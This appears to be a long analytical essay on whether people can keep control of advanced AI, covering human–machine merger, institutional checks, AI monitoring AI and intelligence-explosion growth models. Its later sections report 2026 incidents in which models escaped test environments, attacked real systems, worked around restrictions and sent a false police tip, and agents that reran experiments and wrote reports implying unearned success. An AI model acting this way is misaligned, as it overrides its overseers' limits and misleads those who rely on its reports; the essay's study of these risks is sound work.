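Mowshowitz considers a proposal from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, for people to use well-aligned AI systems to watch the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that people will quickly lose control on the present path. His proposal would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Even with a cap, competition between countries might lead people to hand over control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

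Mowshowitz argues by eliminating alternatives, so his conclusion depends on whether his list of them is complete, and he says he would welcome a better plan. His own exception, a lasting ban on superintelligence, would also have to be stable despite two problems. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips from inspectors could use them to start an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Alexander adds that as chips and algorithms improve, people may one day be able to train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns.

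## The view that people can stay in charge

People who think humanity can keep control without banning superintelligence have very different reasons. Some expect people to merge with their machines and so keep up with them. Others think power comes mainly from institutions, such as courts, companies and armies, which people could keep running however clever AI became. A more cautious group thinks people will keep control only if they design AI and institutions for that purpose.

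### Growing with the machines

Vinge doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine or bind it with rules. He preferred what he called intelligence amplification, in which researchers use computers to make people smarter instead of building a separate mind. The first superhuman minds might still care about ordinary people if they had once been people themselves. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that this approach was probably easier than pure AI because the human brain already contained solutions to the hardest design problems. He suggested modest first projects, such as letting people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams.

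Vinge was not sure they would. Human beings evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought an entirely new mind might be kinder than one that had grown out of "fang and talon". He also wondered how much sympathy a vastly enlarged mind could have for the person it used to be.

Kurzweil has fewer doubts. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that after the singularity there would be no distinction between human and machine. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud. By 2045 such connections would have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. On this view machines cannot surpass people or take control from them, because the most intelligent machines will be parts of people.

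Chess players have tried something like Vinge's teams. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For some years a good human partner made a chess program stronger. Then the programs improved so much that the partner could add little, and today a person who overrules a top program usually picks a worse move.

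Those players used screens and keyboards, and Kurzweil expects a much closer link. But the brain may limit how fast that link can be. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at about ten bits per second, whether typing or solving a Rubik's cube. They predicted that a brain with an implant would communicate with a computer at about the same rate.

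Suppose a decision takes an unaided person an hour of thought, and an implant passes nine tenths of the thinking to software that is a thousand times faster. The software finishes its share in about three seconds, but the brain still needs six minutes for the rest. Software working alone would need under four seconds, so it would be about a hundred times faster than the enhanced person. If the brain did only a thousandth of the thinking, the enhanced person would take about seven seconds, which might be close enough to compete, but almost none of their thinking would then happen in the brain they were born with.

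Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, and the nonbiological part of their intelligence to become by far the larger part. He regards a person as a pattern that can survive while the material underneath it changes, as the body's material does already. Even if he is right, the new part might not pursue the person's own aims. A company would have to build and update it, probably in its own data centre. If an update slowly changed what people wanted, they would lose their autonomy and feel content about it. Merging would therefore depend on alignment as much as any other plan does. The best defence of merging is that people could go slowly, trying each small addition and removing it if they disliked the result, but they couldn't do this if they had to keep pace with pure software.

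A limit on AI would ease that pressure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would let their proposed limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. In principle, AI would then advance only as people caught up.

### Those who decline

Even if merger worked, some people would refuse it. Kurzweil called them "Mostly Original Substrate Humans" in 1999. They might live like the Amish, who reject many modern technologies. Amish communities in the United States run much of their own lives, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But their personal autonomy depends on the country's courts, and they have only a small share in collective control.

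Unlike the Amish, unenhanced people would at first be the majority, so they could vote for rules that protected them unless the enhanced minority out-argued them. Voting would become much harder to organize if minds could run as software, since someone could then make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. If every copy had a vote, the copies would soon outnumber everyone else, but denying them all the vote would leave a large population of highly intelligent people without political rights, which would not be very stable either.

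### Capability and power

Others think people can stay in charge of machines without matching their intelligence. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They apply the word "normal" even to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should control, and its effects will spread over decades because people and organizations take time to adopt new tools. They reject technological determinism, the belief that technology itself determines how society changes. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

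Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on a distinction between capability, which is what an AI system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system might be capable of running a chain of pharmacies better than any manager, but it has no power over them until somebody gives it the passwords, a budget and the legal authority to order drugs. People today have much the same brains as Stone Age people but far more power, because they have inherited tools, knowledge and organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to people's power in the same way.

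Bostrom and MIRI expect great capability to bring great power, so they focus on the goals a powerful system would have. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. Companies could give each system only the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of work to make up a growing share of people's jobs. Crane operators already do something similar when they decide where to put a steel beam they could never lift themselves.

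The view that people can stay in charge fairly describes how most organizations treat powerful equipment. But people may choose to give AI power because it is useful. If a pharmacy's AI system orders drugs more cheaply than its managers do, the owners have a reason to let it order without asking, and so do their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI is bad business. The history of self-driving taxis offers some support. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept its permits and grew.

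Cruise failed because everyone could see what had gone wrong and a regulator had the authority to act. A company that hands its decisions to AI one at a time, and makes more money each year, may never have such a visible failure. Commercial caution therefore protects people better against accidents than against gradual disempowerment.

### What changed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the claim that companies would control their own systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also admit that they had paid too little attention to what might go wrong while companies were still developing and testing a system, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining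 weak in others.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think much of their position has held up. The public learned what the agents were doing while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This suggests that dangerous behaviour will appear in mild forms first and give people time to respond. The evidence is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from systems that were easy to catch. Omohundro's chess robot would also look harmless until it was likely to succeed in resisting. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep pace with AI, but only if companies and governments invest in them.

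Two months later, they and Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, founded a research organization called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's abilities.

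Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. People who believe that superintelligence will transform everything tend to ignore the trials, while people who want to preserve existing arrangements often cite them without considering how they could change. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe, for instance by replacing some tests on patients with computer simulations. Such changes would let people benefit from fast AI while still making the decisions.

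In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control did not require drastic policy interventions. Now they and Bommasani write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change and broad societal resilience". The interventions they had opposed were mostly restrictions on AI itself, which they thought would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, so this is not quite a reversal. But it does make their optimism more conditional, since people would have to use any time that slow institutions give them to reform those institutions.

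AI may also damage the institutions that are supposed to keep it in check. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) makes the strongest form of this objection, claiming that present AI systems are likely to destroy crucial civic institutions because of how the systems work. On this account, institutions adapt and stay legitimate because the people inside them deal with one another, hear other views and feel able to challenge the usual way of doing things. A junior doctor who asks a colleague about a strange result may find that the whole ward has been misreading a test. If she asks an AI system instead, she may get a better answer, but her colleagues will not learn that they have been misreading the test.

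If that is right, control could weaken long before any machine is intelligent enough to seize it. But "likely to destroy" is a very strong prediction, and the hospital could require doctors to discuss the AI's answers. Kapoor and colleagues would probably treat the objection as another reason for reform. Their harder problem is that reformers would have to work through the same parliaments, universities and agencies that AI was weakening.

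### Lanier's charge

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, attacked the idea of the singularity in *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000). He described a creed among technologists, "cybernetic totalism", whose followers regard people as little more than computers and expect better computers to take over. He thought the creed could do harm even if its predictions were false, because its followers were designing the software that everyone else used.

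Lanier does not think technology creates itself. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, he argued that a society that plays down individual agency is, in practice, denying people influence, dignity and self-determination. One of his examples is translation software, which draws on huge numbers of sentences that human translators have already translated. If people credit the machine instead of the translators, the translators lose income and recognition, and it seems natural that machines should replace them. Recognizing the translators' contribution would allow people to decide to pay them.

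Lanier's argument explains how believing in the singularity might help bring about the predicted loss of control, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong. Factory owners who want to keep their workers can still go bankrupt if their competitors automate, whatever any of them believe about human agency. The argument is most useful against people who call the outcome inevitable and use that as a reason not to try anything else.

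### Ball on the "silent consensus"

Dean Ball of OpenAI, a former White House adviser, thinks most of the AI industry has made that mistake. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. He stressed that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The consensus he describes is that AI will surpass people and increasingly run companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told the audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"* (2026).

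The AI company employee who told Teslo that he saw no option but rule by AI fits this description. Teslo was struck by how casually he said it. However, Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has denied and disavowed the consensus.

Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from jobs. He said that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there is now. This is a reasonable criticism of their forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that people will stay in charge, since firms may take years to reorganize around a new technology and then change quickly. People can also keep their jobs and still lose collective control. Ball conceded that he might be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by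 people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

Ball thinks the industry has many ideas about technology but lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". He outlined his own in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which sets out his team's principles. Under these principles, human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that would now seem alien. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this somewhat reduces security and economic growth. Collective action should be as narrow as possible where a danger requires it.

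Ball takes his model from the American founders, who wanted ambition to check ambition. He wants to keep any person, company or small group from dominating the rest, and any lone individual from easily harming millions. His model does not require everyone to have equal power over AI, since the founders borrowed their language from Newton's physics, and a solar system has a sun and planets of very different sizes.

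His most specific proposal, which he calls bounded legibility, is that any high-stakes AI action affecting a bystander's safety or property should be traceable to a responsible person or to an organization that people control. If an AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account, investigators could find out who had sent it. Someone who asked an AI about an embarrassing illness, or used it to write a political pamphlet, could stay anonymous.

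Traceability would help courts hold people responsible, which matters much more once millions of agents are at work. It would help less with a company whose human directors approved everything its AI recommended, because every action would be traced to a person who had not really decided anything. Ball himself quotes James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" cannot restrain power, and he presents his principles as the start of a research programme.

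An OpenAI employee who writes as roon described the main obstacle in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Opposing the transfer of control to AI is easy in principle, he wrote, but for decades nothing has predicted an organization's success better than betting on the future of machines. Organizations therefore end up hastening that future, whatever their intentions. Teslo told a reporter that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If they are right that they can't stop themselves, a positive vision will not be enough, and somebody will have to impose limits on all the companies at once.

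Ball hopes for a more modest change in individuals than Kurzweil does. He wants people to use AI to question the world more vigorously and become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". This would not require implants, but people would fall further behind the machines than if they merged with them, as Kurzweil hopes, so they would depend more on institutions to protect their share of control.

### Using AI to keep watch on AI

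Boaz Barak proposes having well-aligned AI systems monitor the others. This works only while the aligned systems remain more capable than the misaligned ones, but it does not require every AI to be aligned. That is an advantage because a criminal group or a careless company will probably build a misaligned system eventually.

Barak admits that the present course fails, and Mowshowitz agrees. The plan would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that AI systems double in ability each year, while people's means of monitoring them improve by 50% a year. If monitoring starts out four times as good as it needs to be, the margin disappears in just under five years. If a cap slowed AI's growth to 60% a year, the margin would last about twenty-one years, and at 50% it would never shrink.

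The plan depends on a cap, which Barak does not know how to set, and on people knowing which systems are aligned. If the guards came from the same company as the systems they watched, a hidden fault might affect all of them. Whoever commanded the guards would also have the most capable AI in the world, a position that writers on AI-enabled coups want nobody to hold. Giving several countries and companies their own guards would reduce that danger but make it harder to keep every aligned system ahead of every misaligned one.

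Capping the speed of AI progress requires measuring it first. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would at least show when people were dropping out of the work.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would supply part of what Barak's plan lacks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that human control is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where that threshold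 should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to measure and leaves little room for dispute if everyone uses the same unpublished text. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, who are bad at predicting the next word. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models did it better than their human volunteers. Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a system hard to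 control. Of two models with the same score, one that could run thousands of agents with internet access could be much more dangerous than one that only answered questions.

OpenAI says it unilaterally paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a cautious company does not fall behind the others.

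## Whether AI progress could outrun human steering

Shared rules take time to agree. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which the original draft had not covered. They could do this because AI had changed a good deal, but not so much that the draft could no longer be adapted. If AI had changed as much in those three years as people might expect in thirty, the finished law would have covered systems no longer in use.

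The speed of AI progress matters more to some accounts of losing control than to others. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organizations to set the speed of change, which would leave time to correct mistakes. A takeover by a single system, or a coup by the few people with access to it, becomes much easier if that system can get far ahead before anyone responds. Gradual disempowerment could happen whether progress is fast or slow. Slow progress would give people more chances to stop it, though they might not take them.

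### When improvement speeds itself up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each round of improvement would be quicker or slower than the last. In a simple model from the economics of research, the answer depends on one number, *r*. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research that improves AI and run on a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a given chip can do, so doubling it doubles the research the same chips can do each month. The number *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

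Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, because the easier discoveries come first. But the systems now do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last.

If *r* is 0.5, this factor is 2. When the first doubling takes six months, the second takes twelve and the third twenty-four. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take more than 500 years. If *r* is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so the first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and all ten take just under twenty months. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

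When *r* is 2, the model's doubling times add up to only 20.5 months, by which point efficiency would have doubled infinitely many times. The model must break down before then, because a chip can perform only so many operations a second. Long before that point, the best ideas would run out, which would lower *r*, and some experiments would take as long as ever. The model therefore cannot predict how far an explosion would go, though it can describe how one starts.

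A short burst might still outrun institutions. If *r* were 2 for the first five doublings and then dropped to 0.5, software would become 32 times as efficient in about seventeen months before progress slowed. A law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive well after the burst ended.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a best guess of about 1.2, but they thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both a slowdown and a very fast explosion.

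### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against expecting self-improving machines to gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they surpass humans by orders of magnitude. He considers that prediction extraordinary and thinks its defenders have not supported it. David Chalmers, for instance, assumed that a more intelligent machine would be proportionately better at designing intelligent machines, which Thorstad says is close to assuming the conclusion.

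He also expects a slowdown because good ideas become harder to find, and his main example is computer chips. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. However, the model above already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the chip figures fit a high value of *r*. An 18-fold rise in effort is about four doublings, and density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of density. Software may improve less than chips did for each doubling of effort, but growing difficulty alone does not rule out an explosion.

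Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Research is only as fast as its slowest essential part, and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

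With ten times the labour and the same chips, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. Adding this formula to the growth model makes each doubling take 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. Even with *r* at 2, the first three doublings would take 6, 5.8 and 5.6 months, which is barely an acceleration. If *r* were below about 1.8, each doubling would take longer than the last. That threshold might be lower in practice, since more efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments.

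Thorstad also cites physical limits. Engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors, and each generation of chip factory costs more. These limits matter less for an explosion driven by better software on existing chips, and that software may have plenty of room to improve. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single advanced AI chip uses.

Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. How small those gains are depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, steady gains in rating multiply the odds of winning. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score about a hundred.

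Thorstad makes a good case against an intelligence explosion that continues until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. He does much less to rule out a burst of rapid progress lasting a year or two, and people might lose control during such a burst.

### How much AI research AI now does

The growth model assumes that people no longer do any of the research. Any part they still do does not speed up. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators tried to measure how much of the research machines were doing.

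Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research in February and 26% by the autumn (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's data to suggest that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work may have been the easiest to automate, and Claude could lead a project without finishing it faster or better than a person would.

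OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead counts completed tasks. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved watching over a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% is not a share of all their work.

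METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

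Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling of overall progress means that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

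1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing for training. If computing grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Software progress depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, so labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, maybe ten times.

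Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits her estimate well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement lower, at about five times, and suggests that another model would imply about eight.

The staff's own reports deserve some caution. In a 2025 experiment, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR found that programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

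Tadepalli's criticism is more fundamental. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more computing for experiments, and once he counts that computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The growth model holds hardware fixed, but progress on a growing stock of chips can speed up even when *r* is below 1, so METR's estimate does not show that an explosion has begun. If Tadepalli is right, people could slow an explosion by restricting the chips that companies use for research.

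### Why agents that speed up research still fail at it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got a much less impressive result when it asked AI agents to make a discovery on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. Two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. They had to invent a new way to improve a model after its main training that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

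Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods rather than found a new one. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their written reports implied that they had succeeded. Newer models that had probably met the human technique in their training data still failed to match it fully, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as having one. This is one test based on one paper, but it is the closest of these measurements to the growth model's assumption that AI does research without people.

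These results could all be true, even though they look inconsistent. Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, with 10 spent choosing the question and judging the results and 30 spent writing code and running experiments. If AI cuts the 30 hours to 3, the researcher finishes in 13 hours and can do about three times as many projects, even though the AI contributed no good ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress nearly twice as fast, even without more chips. The AI would have done most of the work, but it could not have done the project alone.

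If the dishonest reports meant the researcher had to spend 10 extra hours checking the AI's work, the project would take 23 hours and the speedup would fall from about three times to 1.7 times. A company could skip these checks to save time, but then it would be letting AI steer the research.

Research output does not grow as fast as code output either. Anthropic's programmers were producing eight times as much code. In a note of 8 July, METR (2026) calculated that if coding had taken half their time, their total output would rise by about 2.8 times. This is far below the tenfold increase Cotra infers for the autumn, so either AI improved very quickly in between, it helped with much more than coding, or one of the estimates is wrong.

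### Whether makers can steer the systems they have

The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet rely on their AI systems to stay within limits, which makes fast progress more worrying. In July, for example, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mistaking real targets for simulated ones does not seem to fully explain the models' behavior. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still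 took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

Anthropic called this behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or worked with other agents. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. During one evaluation in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the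 overall impact minimal, but the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip.

In these cases, the models were pursuing tasks that people had set, and they treated limits as obstacles. None of the cases looks like an attempt to take control. This is less sinister than a hidden plan, but MIRI expects customers to pay for this sort of persistence, and in more capable models it could do much more damage than a false tip.

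Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive faults it does not know about are very unlikely. Safeguards should catch much of what remains. Anthropic lists several ways this reasoning might fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaved well only in tests, the results would be far less useful as evidence.

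METR published its review of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

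This is only mildly reassuring, because faster AI research would make models more capable. Good safeguards might still protect people from a more capable model, but a safety case that depends on the models' limited ability will stop holding as they improve.

Companies try to deal with this by setting thresholds in advance and adding precautions when a model crosses one. Anthropic has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress. In August it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models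 was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. A threshold gives little warning if a company and its evaluators cannot tell for months whether a model has crossed it.

### What would settle the question

The most informative test of an explosion would hold computing fixed, as the model does. A company could set aside a small stock of chips, let AI systems do all the research on them, and record how long each doubling of software efficiency took. If the times shrank over several doublings, *r* would be above whatever threshold the bottlenecks impose, and Thorstad's expectation of a slowdown would be wrong for at least that period. If the times lengthened, an explosion in software alone would be unlikely unless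 AI found a better way to do research. The stock of chips would have to be small because running the experiment on the company's full supply might start an explosion.

An earlier sign would be agents repeatedly matching human innovations in tests like InnovationEval, across many papers and with honest reports of their results. This may be hard to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

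A test of human steering would measure how long people take to find and correct a fault in an AI model. Outside evaluators could plant hidden faults in a company's models without telling the staff who monitor them, then record how many the staff find and how quickly. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether detection was keeping up with AI progress. Even if the staff found every planted fault, they might still miss real ones that are better hidden.

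The results would be most useful when compared. Anthropic's two-month delay over the Philadelphia tip did little harm when a doubling took six months. With *r* at 2, the fifth doubling would take six weeks, so a faulty system could do all the research for its successor before anyone noticed the fault.

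## Whether popular influence depends on human work

If everyone in a country stopped working tomorrow, the government would soon run short of money, food and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, who warn of gradual disempowerment, and Drago and Laine, who warn of an "intelligence curse", both assume that this dependence on human work is a large part of why states and markets serve ordinary people. They could be wrong if human work keeps its value even when machines can do all of it, or if people keep their influence after their work has lost its value.

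### What an hour of work would be worth

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, finds that people in such an economy would still earn wages. Chips would be scarce, and a person who did a job would free some of them for other uses. But no employer would pay more than the cost of having computers do the same work, so

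hourly wage ≤ price of a chip-hour × chip-hours needed to do an hour of that person's work.

Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $2, and software needs 20 chip-hours to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour. Replacing an hour of her work then costs $40, so a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour keeps her job. If better software needs only 6 chip-hours, the cost falls to $12, and she must accept $12 an hour or find work that is harder for computers. If she is also good at calming angry customers, which takes software 9 chip-hours for each hour of hers, she could earn up to $18 an hour doing that. In Restrepo's model, her wage eventually stops falling because software cannot become more efficient forever and a chip always has some other valuable use.

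Restrepo applies the same cap to jobs that seem to need a human touch. He thinks a machine could compensate with extra computing, for instance by being available at any hour and knowing a patient's whole history. If a machine therapist needed 100 chip-hours to replace an hour of a human's work, the human could charge up to $200 an hour. But some patients might refuse a machine at any price, and the cap would not apply to them.

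Restrepo proves that workers' total wages would not fall if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, since workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and go on producing what they produce now. But if data centres bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone might be unable to afford either. Restrepo answers that wages and income from land would still rise combined, and that people own the land too. This would not help people who own no land, such as tenant farmers.

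While wages stayed level, the rest of the economy would grow with the supply of chips. If *H* is the computing needed to replace everyone's work and *Q* is all the computing there is, labour's share of income can be no more than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

The limit is 50% when *Q* equals *H*, 10% when *Q* is nine times *H*, and 1% when *Q* is ninety-nine times *H*. Workers would end this process no poorer than they began it, but almost all the income would go to whoever owned the chips.

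AI could take a while to overtake human work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 10²² operations a second in 2025, about one eight-hundredth of the lower total. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach the lower total in about ten years and the higher one in about twenty. AI could overtake human work sooner than that, because doing a person's job may take far less computing than imitating the whole brain.

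### Why comparative advantage does not keep wages high

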